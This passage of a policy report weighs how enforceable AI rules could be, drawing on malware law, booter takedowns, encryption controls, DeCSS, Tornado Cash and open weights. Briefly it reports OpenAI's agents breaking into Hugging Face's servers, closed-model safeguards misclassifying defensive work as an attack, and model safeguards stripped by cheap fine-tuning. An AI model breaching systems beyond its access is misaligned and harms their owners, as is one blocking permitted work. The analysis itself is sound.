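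Human rights groups instead object that the convention requires governments to set up broad electronic surveillance for investigating crimes that go far beyond attacks on computers, as they state in epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Global Partners Digital reports in *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* that the members haven't settled how much access such groups will have to their meetings, and it expects the question to come up at a session in January 2027.

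### Did the Budapest treaty deter attacks?

Most of the measurements concern denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. These attacks are easier to count than most crimes because outsiders can see the traffic.

Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Budapest treaty reduced attacks on a country by 11.8 per cent on average, and by up to 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced it without reservations, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), the university of one of the researchers. The researchers calculated that enforcement could have spared 96 computers per country per day from attack.

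Countries that joined with reservations saw no decline. A refusal to preserve stored computer data for other countries seemed to matter especially. This suggests attackers care about whether investigators in two countries can work together. This finding fits the deterrence model, since a lack of foreign evidence makes punishment less likely without changing the penalty.

Attacks rose in countries that did not enforce the treaty, so some attackers had chosen other targets. The worldwide reduction must have been smaller than the reduction in the countries that enforced it, and the researchers warn that the deterrent effect of partial enforcement is ambiguous at best. Countries also chose whether to join. If governments that took cybercrime seriously both joined and improved their defences, some of the reduction attributed to the treaty may have come from better security.

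Displacement would be a more serious problem with AI. Driving away denial-of-service attacks at least protects a country's own computers, but a reckless AI developer that moves abroad may still build something that harms the country it left.

### Police action against attack services

Most people who launch denial-of-service attacks can't write the software to do it. They pay a few dollars a month to a website called a booter, which attacks any address they enter. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like AI, booters give unskilled people an ability that used to require expertise.

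*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Its main data came from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for the badly configured computers they use to multiply their traffic. The paper modelled the normal trend and seasonal variation in attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the modelled level. Five such periods closely matched known interventions.

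*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study a larger operation. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, which took half of the working services offline. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 covered 13 more domains.

The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much each action reduced the year's attacks, assuming attacks would otherwise have continued at a steady rate. For example, a 30 per cent fall lasting 13 weeks reduces the year's attacks by 7.5 per cent.

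| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Seizure of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| Sentencing of a creator of the Mirai malware and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
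| Seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | 2.3–4.6% |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | None |

These effects are real but small, and they may be overstated. Collier and colleagues started from the dips and then looked for a police action to explain each one, which makes it more likely that some of the matches are coincidences. The December figures are uncertain because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound.

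The declines differed between countries, which is the best evidence that the police caused them. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States, Germany, France and Poland but not significantly in Russia, where criminals had little reason to fear extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge.

Seized services came back quickly. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter that returned three days after the seizures of December 2018, under a domain its owners had registered in advance. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. The revived sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks still recovered within weeks, so most of them probably came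 from a smaller group of committed customers or from services the police had missed.

The longest decline began when HackForums, a large discussion site for hackers, stopped letting booters advertise. Collier and colleagues report that the immediate cause of the ban was a phone call between the site's owner and an FBI agent. Payment companies also disrupted booters. After PayPal closed accounts linked to them, only 11 per cent of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin, though the service probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

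Advertising was one of the cheapest measures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

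Booter customers are probably unusually easy to frighten. Many wrongly believe the services are legal, and hardly any hide their identities. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a server that conceals the visitor's address, and none through the anonymity network Tor. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people once they had registered, to make customers distrust the whole market. Scher suggests that undercover officers could similarly pose as a secret AI project to catch chip owners willing to rent to one.

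*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the later study, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a success. That seems right for denial-of-service attacks, because the harm depends largely on the number of attacks. A similar result would be much less reassuring for an AI system that could help make a biological weapon, because the main danger there comes from the few people who are committed to making one.

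### Ransomware

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record, so analysts can estimate the total. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023, roughly double the year before, and about $814 million in 2024. The total for 2025 was also a little over $800 million.

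The fall in 2024 followed two large police operations. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted ALPHV, a leading ransomware group, and in February 2024 police from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active one. LockBit had a new website within five days. Hackers working with ALPHV went on to attack Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, and collected $22 million before the group's leaders disappeared with the money. But LockBit never regained its former position, partly because the police had exposed how it worked and its partners no longer trusted it.

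The timing suggests that the operations helped, but earlier years give reason to doubt that police caused the whole fall. In January 2023 the FBI announced that it had infiltrated another large group, Hive, and given victims the keys to unlock their files, which it said had saved them $130 million. Ransom payments still reached a record high that year. Payments also depend on whether victims have good backups, what their insurers advise, and whether a few very large companies pay. In 2025 groups claimed many more victims than in 2024, but total payments barely changed. The average victim therefore seems to have paid less, which backups would explain better than arrests would.

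Dmitry Khoroshev, whom the US and British governments identified as LockBit's leader, is Russian and remains free. Russia has occasionally arrested ransomware criminals, most notably members of REvil in January 2022, but its cooperation with Western police largely ended after it invaded Ukraine the following month. Some states also commit these crimes themselves. North Korea uses hackers to raise money and is unlikely to prosecute them, whatever treaties it signs.

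### How much of the protection came from law

None of these studies can show how much malware there would be if it were legal. Researchers can measure what happens after a police operation, but the criminal law was in force both before and after it. The small effects in the table are those of a little extra enforcement, so we can learn hardly anything from them about the value of the basic prohibition. Most programmers never write malware, and some presumably refrain because it is a crime. If it were legal, ordinary companies would sell it, with salaries, advertising and customer support.

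Much of the protection has nevertheless come from better software. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so computers with the update were safe from infection over the network. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it continued. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the attack, but he has never appeared in court.

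Hutchins's own history illustrates how rarely authorities find private code before someone sells or uses it. As a teenager he wrote Kronos, a program that steals bank passwords, and an associate sold it on criminal forums. The FBI arrested Hutchins years after he wrote it, three months after WannaCry. He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to time served, citing his later work against malware.

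Vu and colleagues note that companies such as Cloudflare also defend against denial-of-service attacks by filtering out malicious traffic before it reaches a website, which has made the most common booter attacks less effective. APNIC explains that seizures alone do little for victims because the badly configured computers that multiply the traffic stay online, where another booter can use them. Fixing those computers would protect people from every booter, including those that the police never find.

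Law and defence also support each other. Researchers find many of the flaws that companies fix, so a badly written hacking law can reduce the protection that patches provide. By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply patches, and manufacturers are much easier to find than malware authors.

### AI makes hacking easier

Writing malware used to require some skill, which limited how many people could do it even though computers were cheap. Criminal markets weakened this limit by selling ready-made tools, and AI is weakening it further.

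*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, summarises the year's evidence. In May, Google described criminals preparing a mass attack through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to develop the attack code. In June, Anthropic reported that people were increasingly using models to write malware and steal passwords and data. In July, OpenAI said it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to lower the barrier to entry for a growing range of attackers.

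RUSI notes that most of the documented activity involved closed models. But developers can watch for misuse only on their own servers, so the true share involving open-weight models could be much higher.

AI can weaken the deterrent effect of the law even if the law stays the same. If more people can write malware, the same number of police officers have more suspects to investigate, and each suspect's chance of punishment falls. AI may also let criminals write malware without hiring a programmer who might inform on them. But if a criminal uses a closed model, the company has a record of the requests that could serve as evidence, and it can close the account.

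### What carries over to AI rules

The malware record suggests that governments can't stop people from writing harmful code in private. Police found out about Morris, de Guzman and Hutchins only after their programs had left their computers. The record also suggests that enforcement can reduce harm at other points. Attacks on British targets stopped growing when potential customers learned that buying them was illegal, and booters lost business when a forum and a payment company turned them away. The corresponding targets for AI would be the sites that host models, the companies that rent out chips, and the people who sell access to a dangerous system.

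A law modelled on Article 6 would cover few AI models, because a general-purpose model isn't designed primarily for crime, even if criminals find it useful. It would be easier to prosecute the maker of a service such as WormGPT, which was advertised to hackers in 2023 as a chatbot without ethical limits. Most models with their refusals removed fall between these two cases. Many users want one for harmless reasons, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the person who altered it intended. A safety requirement would also have to apply to careless developers who intend no harm, so it would need a different test, such as the amount of compute used in training or the model's measured abilities.

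AI should be easier to regulate than malware in some respects. Most malware authors intend to commit a crime, whereas most AI developers would probably obey a ban, as Scher expects. Malware has also never had a bottleneck like the chips a frontier model needs.

Other differences make AI harder to control by law. Malware usually has victims who notice and call the police, while an unsafe training run may show no sign of trouble until the model causes serious harm. Malware also tends to become less effective as people install updates, as WannaCry did, whereas a published model keeps its abilities and people can find new uses for them. Society has been able to tolerate frequent violations of hacking laws because it can usually recover from a cyberattack by restoring computers from backups.

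## What happened when states tried to stop published code

Authorities mostly enforce malware laws after a program has harmed somebody. Governments and companies have also tried to stop people from distributing code that many wanted to use lawfully. The best-known attempts targeted an encryption program, a program that unlocks DVDs and a service that hides cryptocurrency payments. In all three cases, the code was public before anyone took legal action, as open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are now.

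### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could use it freely at home, but sending it abroad without a licence was a crime.

In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill with a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages. Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, feared that a binding law would follow. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts email, and gave it away so that many people would have it before it could be made illegal, as he explained in a court declaration published by EFF, a digital rights group. According to Zimmermann (2021), he sent it to a couple of friends on June 5, and it went onto the internet the next day.

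PGP soon turned up in London and Moscow. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reports that US Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about its "export". A federal grand jury in San Jose took up the case. Prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators abroad only through their lawyers, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. The prosecutors' case was awkward because somebody else had put the program on the internet.

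The case became more awkward in March 1995, when MIT Press published PGP's source code as a $55 book. The publisher had already asked the government about exporting it. According to BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, if officials allowed the export, they would struggle to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime. But if they refused, a court would probably overrule them and might endanger all the encryption rules. Prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996.

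At the end of that year the government moved most encryption off the weapons list but still required a licence to export it in electronic form. The new rules exempted printed books, so an American could mail a book of code to Norway without a licence but needed one to email the same code. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version on thousands of pages and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program.

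### Bernstein, Junger and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, some instructions and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, the department clarified that he could publish the paper but not the code or the instructions.

Bernstein argued that the licence was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The trial court agreed. On May 6, 1999, an appeals panel upheld that decision by two votes to one, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). The panel objected that officials had no clear criteria or firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a proper review in court.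 It limited its ruling to source code and said not all software was expressive.

The victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew the original panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never decided the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case so that he could post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials had allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code but not the electronic version. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

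By then the government had lifted the main controls. From January 2000 companies could export most encryption products after a single government review, and anyone could post free source code online after telling officials where to find it. The court cases were only one reason for the change. Software companies had also lobbied for years against rules that handed sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, credited the change to the controversy over the investigation, which had also made PGP more popular.

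### The program that unlocked DVDs

The government largely lost the encryption cases. The side that wanted a ban won the next big dispute over code, but copies spread anyway.

Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. The hacker magazine *2600* put a copy on its website, and the studios sued its publisher, Eric Corley, under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing tools that bypass copy protection.

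A New York judge ordered the magazine to remove the program and to stop deliberately linking to other copies. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001) an appeals court upheld both orders. It agreed that code is speech, but held that the law targeted what DeCSS did to a DVD, not what it expressed. Congress could therefore restrict the program about as easily as other conduct that happens to involve speech.

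Meanwhile, hundreds of other websites had posted the program. Protesters printed it on T-shirts and rewrote it as a long poem in haiku. One mathematician found a prime number whose digits decoded to the text of a version of the program. A computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University collected these versions to show how hard it is to distinguish a program from a description of one.

In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against another publisher of DeCSS. The studios' licensing body had claimed the encryption method as a trade secret, but the court found that the method was already so widely known that the order could no longer protect much. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

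### Why copying networks survive

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, tried to explain in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why legal attacks on file copying kept failing. They started by assuming that some users would always obtain a widely distributed file in a form they could copy, that people would copy files that interested them if they could, and that fast connections linked those people to one another.

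One successful copier is therefore enough, because the first unprotected copy can supply everyone else, however good the protection is. The engineers use the word "darknet" for all the ways people then share copies. A darknet needs ways to add, transmit, search for and store files, and devices that can use them.

Legal attacks work best against the parts of a file-sharing network that depend on a few identifiable people. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, kept a central index of songs, so a court order could close it. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but most users only took files, so lawyers could target the small minority who supplied them. The engineers expected such attacks to push copying into small groups of friends. A popular file would still reach most groups because many people belong to several.

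The engineers concluded that sellers would have to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, which legal music services later did with some success. Their argument shows that enforcement is unlikely to eliminate every copy. Enforcement can still limit distribution, since a file that people can get only through friends reaches fewer of them, and more slowly, than one on a public website.

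### Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash case tested whether a government could stop code that runs without an operator. Payments on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network are public, so anyone can trace them. A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. To withdraw, the user proves mathematically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, which are programs that run on computers across the Ethereum network. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools.

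On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

Several users sued. The law lets the government block the "property" of foreigners, and on November 26, 2024 an appeals court ruled that contracts nobody can change are not property (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*; Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court rejected a comparison with a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). The ruling rests on the wording of the statute. Congress could presumably change that wording, but officials would still be unable to turn the contracts off.

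The government removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025 (Treasury Department, 2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* notes that the government described the removal as its own choice and did not concede that the ruling had forced it. One of the founders stayed on the list.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers than the Treasury had against the contracts. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, though he appealed. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy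 to evade sanctions, and that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both.

Storm asked the judge to acquit him on every count. His lawyers argue that the case would make it a crime to publish decentralised software. Prosecutors answer that he kept working on the service and profited from money laundering. The judge heard both sides in April 2026 but did not rule, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The difference between publishing a program and running a business around it would matter to AI developers too, because many companies that release weights also sell access to the same model.

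### What the controls achieved

None of these campaigns removed the code from the world, but they did change how many people used it and how soon.

The encryption rules kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for years. Companies disliked making one version for Americans and another for everyone else, and the international versions had to be weak. Netscape's international version used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them to break one message in eight days, using computers at the institutions where he worked and studied. No machine could have come close to doing the same with the 128-bit keys in the American version. An expert abroad could download PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser.

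Some of the delay had other causes, including software that was hard to use. In a 1999 usability test, only four of 12 participants correctly signed and encrypted an email with PGP within 90 minutes. The weak versions also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, so attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

DeCSS never became part of mainstream software either. Courts stopped 321 Studios from selling a DVD-copying program in 2004 and RealNetworks from selling another in 2009. Several versions of the Linux operating system still leave out DVD decryption, but users who know where to find it can install it in a few minutes.

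The sanctions on Tornado Cash drove it off large platforms almost at once. GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, removed the program and suspended its developers' accounts. It restored the code in September 2022, after the Treasury said that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss it. Chainalysis estimated that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the first month. North Korean hackers moved to another service, but after police closed it, they appeared to return to Tornado Cash in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force.

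Most of the punishment fell on people who had used their own names. Zimmermann spent three years under investigation, and Storm may go to prison. Nobody has punished the anonymous people who made most of the copies. A developer who expects the same treatment has a reason to publish under a false name or not at all, though big companies can't easily use a false name.

For AI, such a delay would give defenders the extra time Toner wants but do little to stop a small group willing to spend a few days finding a copy.

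### Britain's ban on possession

A ban on possessing software is harder to enforce than a ban on distributing it, because private possession usually doesn't leave the trace that distribution does. Britain already criminalised making or possessing images of child sexual abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords debated it into 2026.

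The offence depends on purpose, as does the malware treaty's article on hacking tools. A general image model is legal even though somebody could misuse it, but a version trained further on abuse images is illegal. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection groups, check whether ordinary models could produce such images. Without an exemption, the tests might have been illegal.

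The offence gives police no new way to find out what is on a private computer. They will mostly find these tools on devices seized for other reasons, typically because the owner shared images or contacted a child. The law should still help, because prosecutors can charge someone who has deleted the images but kept the tool, and because websites have a clear reason to remove such tools. But someone who keeps the file offline and tells nobody is unlikely to be discovered.

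The tools covered by Britain's offence also have almost no lawful use, and hardly anyone defends their owners. A ban on possessing a dangerous general model would lack these advantages. Kimi K3 has many harmless users, as do models with their refusals removed. If a government made it illegal to keep such a model, many of the new offenders would be researchers or hobbyists, and police would be reluctant to search their homes.

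### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that runs a closed model can withdraw it for everyone, as Anthropic did within hours of the government's order in June 2026, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot. Users can run the model without connecting to the developer, and they can ignore updates. If the developer built in an expiry date, users could remove it.

In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link through which anyone could download the weights. Meta had every reason to pursue the leak and sent legal notices to sites that helped spread the weights, but copies remained easy to find. A deliberate release under a free licence would be even harder to undo, because the developer has given users permission to keep and share the model.

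The Microsoft engineers' argument applies to model weights in most respects. Even a large model can be downloaded and stored at home. K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in 35 hours and an ordinary two-terabyte drive can hold. The argument fits less well for hardware, because any computer can play an unlocked film, but running K3 at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips. That is why some people propose a ban on hosting companies. Models small enough to fit on a gaming card don't need that hardware.

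Safeguards built into a model do little to make up for the loss of control over it. Tests reported by CBS News and others in 2026 found that people could quickly bypass or remove the safeguards on published models.

A released model becomes less important with time because most users move to newer ones. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 could still do so in 2036.

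In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights could make matters worse, because users would move to informal channels or foreign providers that nobody audits. No single country could contain files that people copy across borders. Poorer countries would suffer most, since few can train a large model and open weights are one of their main routes to advanced AI. Gomes proposes putting safeguards in the chips instead. He also notes that attackers have removed a closed model's safeguards by paying its developer less than $0.20 to train it further on as few as ten examples.

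That last point is weaker than it seems, because a developer that sells further training can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account and withdraw the altered model. The objection about displacement is stronger, but it applies mainly to models that are already public. If a rule keeps a new model from being released, users have no equivalent to move to until someone else publishes one, which may take months at the current pace.

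### The dispute of July 2026

K3's release set off a public argument about whether governments should restrict open weights. The release rattled Silicon Valley because a Chinese model that anyone could download had come close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2, and Anthropic was not among them.

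Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. It argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can use a good model without training one, that competition lowers prices, and that customers avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can also be stolen or fail, and that if everyone relies on a few, each becomes a single point of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

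Three days later, Dario Amodei responded with a statement of Anthropic's position. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He therefore wanted tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

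Neither side asked for a ban, and both accepted that nobody can undo a release. They disagreed mainly about who gains more from wide access. Amodei thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. He was most worried about biology, where an attacker might need only a capable model and easily available materials, while a defence against a new virus could take years.

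An incident at Hugging Face supports the letter's case in computer security. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's staff investigated with open models because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified their work as an attack. A city facing a new virus has no similar defense. The letter's general claim about defenders therefore seems too broad, and Amodei's proposal to test each model for each danger is more sensible.

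The letter is also vague about timing. A government that waits for a demonstrated harm will miss its best opportunity to act, because the model will already have spread. But testing before release requires testers to predict what users will do to the model over many years, including further training with methods that nobody has invented yet. Amodei's statement mostly passes over this weakness.

Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese government. He thought China might agree to this for biological weapons, which threaten it as well. Until then, an American testing rule would delay American open models while Chinese ones kept coming out. Both sides also had money at stake, since many signatories sell chips or host open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

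The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would bring some releases under review, but it would give Chinese developers no reason to submit theirs.

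### Whether weights are speech

If model weights are speech, the First Amendment restricts American lawmakers' power to require permission before a release, even if they could enforce the requirement.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms as it protected Bernstein's source code, because people write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them at universities. Weights, however, are produced by one machine and read by another, and engineers don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the *Bernstein* panel did not protect.

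Others reached the same view earlier. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) described weights as mainly instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The article argued that the bill would restrict weights because of what they enable, and compared this with a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

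The opposing case is that a language model differs from an ordinary machine because it is made from human expression and produces more of it. Another essay in Lawfare argues that such models therefore have a claim to be "pure speech", which gets the strongest protection. American law also protects people's right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda, so an American who wanted to download a Chinese model might have a claim even though its developer in Beijing had none. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether model weights are.

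If a court treated AI as speech, what a government would have to prove would depend on the kind of rule. The table follows Mark and Scher's account of these requirements.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing particular information | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Secrecy for AI research |
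| Rule aimed at particular content | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it | A test for weapons instructions in a model's answers |
| Rule aimed at function, whatever the content | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it | A limit on releasing models that can run cyberattacks |
| Licence before publication | Clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a court, and proof from the government when it refuses | Approval before releasing weights |

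Courts have often accepted rules aimed at the function of code. Besides *Corley*, Mark and Scher cite cases in which judges allowed the prosecution of an engineer who exported nuclear reactor software and allowed restrictions on computer files for making guns. They also think a rule aimed at content could survive if it concerned biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack.

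Secrecy for research would be much harder to defend. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubt that judges would accept an uncertain danger from AI as proof of immediate damage. The draft treaty's research ban would therefore be its most vulnerable part in an American court, as well as the hardest to enforce. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents their tentative analysis as a starting point for later work.

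The uncertainty matters less for a licence to publish weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises lawmakers to build in free-speech protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. By Mark and Scher's list, the law would need published safety criteria and a short deadline for the agency, which would have to be ready to defend in court its reasons for refusing a licence. The June order against Anthropic, a private letter with immediate effect, met hardly any of these conditions.

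The protections would make a licensing law slower to write and easier for developers to challenge. Clear criteria would be the hardest part because, as Hadfield points out, nobody knows how much testing is enough. If an agency's criteria were vague, it might lose in court, and the developer could then publish the weights before the agency wrote clearer criteria.

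## How many violations a safety rule can survive

A developer who published weights while a court challenge delayed a licensing rule would be one exception. How much one exception matters depends on how harm grows with the number of violators.

Fraud committed with AI is an additive harm, meaning that each violation does limited damage and the total is the sum. In a single-event harm, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help, one violation can do most of the damage. Much of the dispute over enforceability stems from disagreement over which kind of harm to expect from AI.

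### The chance of at least one violation

Suppose that N people or organisations are able to break a rule, and that each does so in a given year with probability q. Each obeys with probability 1 − q. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 1 − q multiplied by itself N times, so

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Capable actors (N) | Chance that each violates (q) | Expected violations (N × q) | Chance of at least one |
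|---|---|---|---|
| 20 laboratories | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| A million individuals | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| The same million, after deterrence cuts q by 90% | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| The same million, after deterrence cuts q by 99.9% | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Each individual in the second row is a thousand times less likely than a laboratory to break the rule, but there are so many individuals that a violation is almost certain. Nick Bostrom (2019) notes more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the chance of someone acting approaches one as the number of independent actors grows.

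In the third row, the rule stops nine violations out of ten. If each violation does $1 million of damage, the expected damage falls from $10 million a year to $1 million, which most governments would call a success. But if one violation is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe falls only from near certainty to 63 per cent. Getting it down to 1 per cent would take a thousandfold cut in q from its original level. Penalties may not be able to do that, because the people who keep breaking a rule longest are the ones who don't fear punishment.

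Partial enforcement still delays the first violation. If it cuts the expected number of violations from ten a year to one, the average wait for the first rises from about five weeks to a year. But low yearly risks add up. If nothing changes, the laboratories' 18 per cent yearly risk of at least one violation becomes 87 per cent over ten years.

### Violators who influence one another

The formula assumes that no laboratory's decision affects another's, which is seldom true in AI. Suppose all 20 laboratories rely on the same safety test, which has a 1 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance of at least one violation is then 1 per cent instead of 18 per cent, but if the test fails, all 20 break the rule together. The expected number of violations is 0.2 either way. This kind of dependence lowers the risk of single-event harms, but for additive harms it leaves the expected damage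 the same and concentrates it in rarer, larger disasters.

Competition increases q itself. Bostrom describes a leading developer who must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. If such pressure raised each laboratory's chance of a violation from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one violation would rise from 18 to 88 per cent.

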